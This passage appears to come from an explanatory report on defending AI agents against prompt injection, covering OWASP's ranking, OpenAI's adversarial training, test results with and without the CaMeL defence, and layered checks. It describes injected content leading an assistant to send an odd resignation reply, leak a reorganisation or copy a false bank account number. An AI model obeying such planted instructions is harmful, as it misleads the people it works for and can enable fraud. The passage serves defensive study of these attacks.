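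David C notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications. The ranking reflects how urgent the problem is, not whether anyone can eliminate it.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares it to social engineering, based on the most effective real attacks the company has seen.

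OpenAI is more optimistic than the NCSC about training. It trained its browser agent against an automated attacker that could read the agent's full reasoning. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do. It wants users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker too.

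In the newest results, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, which supports leaving CaMeL out. On that test, CaMeL would have reduced the number of completed tasks without preventing any successful attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, because adaptive attackers in large competitions have broken every leading model tested. Even for the same kind of fixed attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends to 0.4%.

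Training covers more kinds of failure than action checks do. Only a capable model can detect that a resignation letter makes no sense as an out-of-office reply, or that a polite answer reveals the reorganisation. Code is better when the rule is definite and even a single failure is unacceptable. An operator who trusts a new model enough to drop CaMeL or FIDES can keep the domain check with almost no drawback, since it blocks only mail the company has already forbidden.

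The false bank account number may get past all of these measures, because the assistant does nothing forbidden when it copies the number into an internal summary. The company's payment system can still catch it by comparing the account number with the one on file for the supplier. If they don't match, the system can hold the payment until someone has called the supplier at a phone number the company already had.
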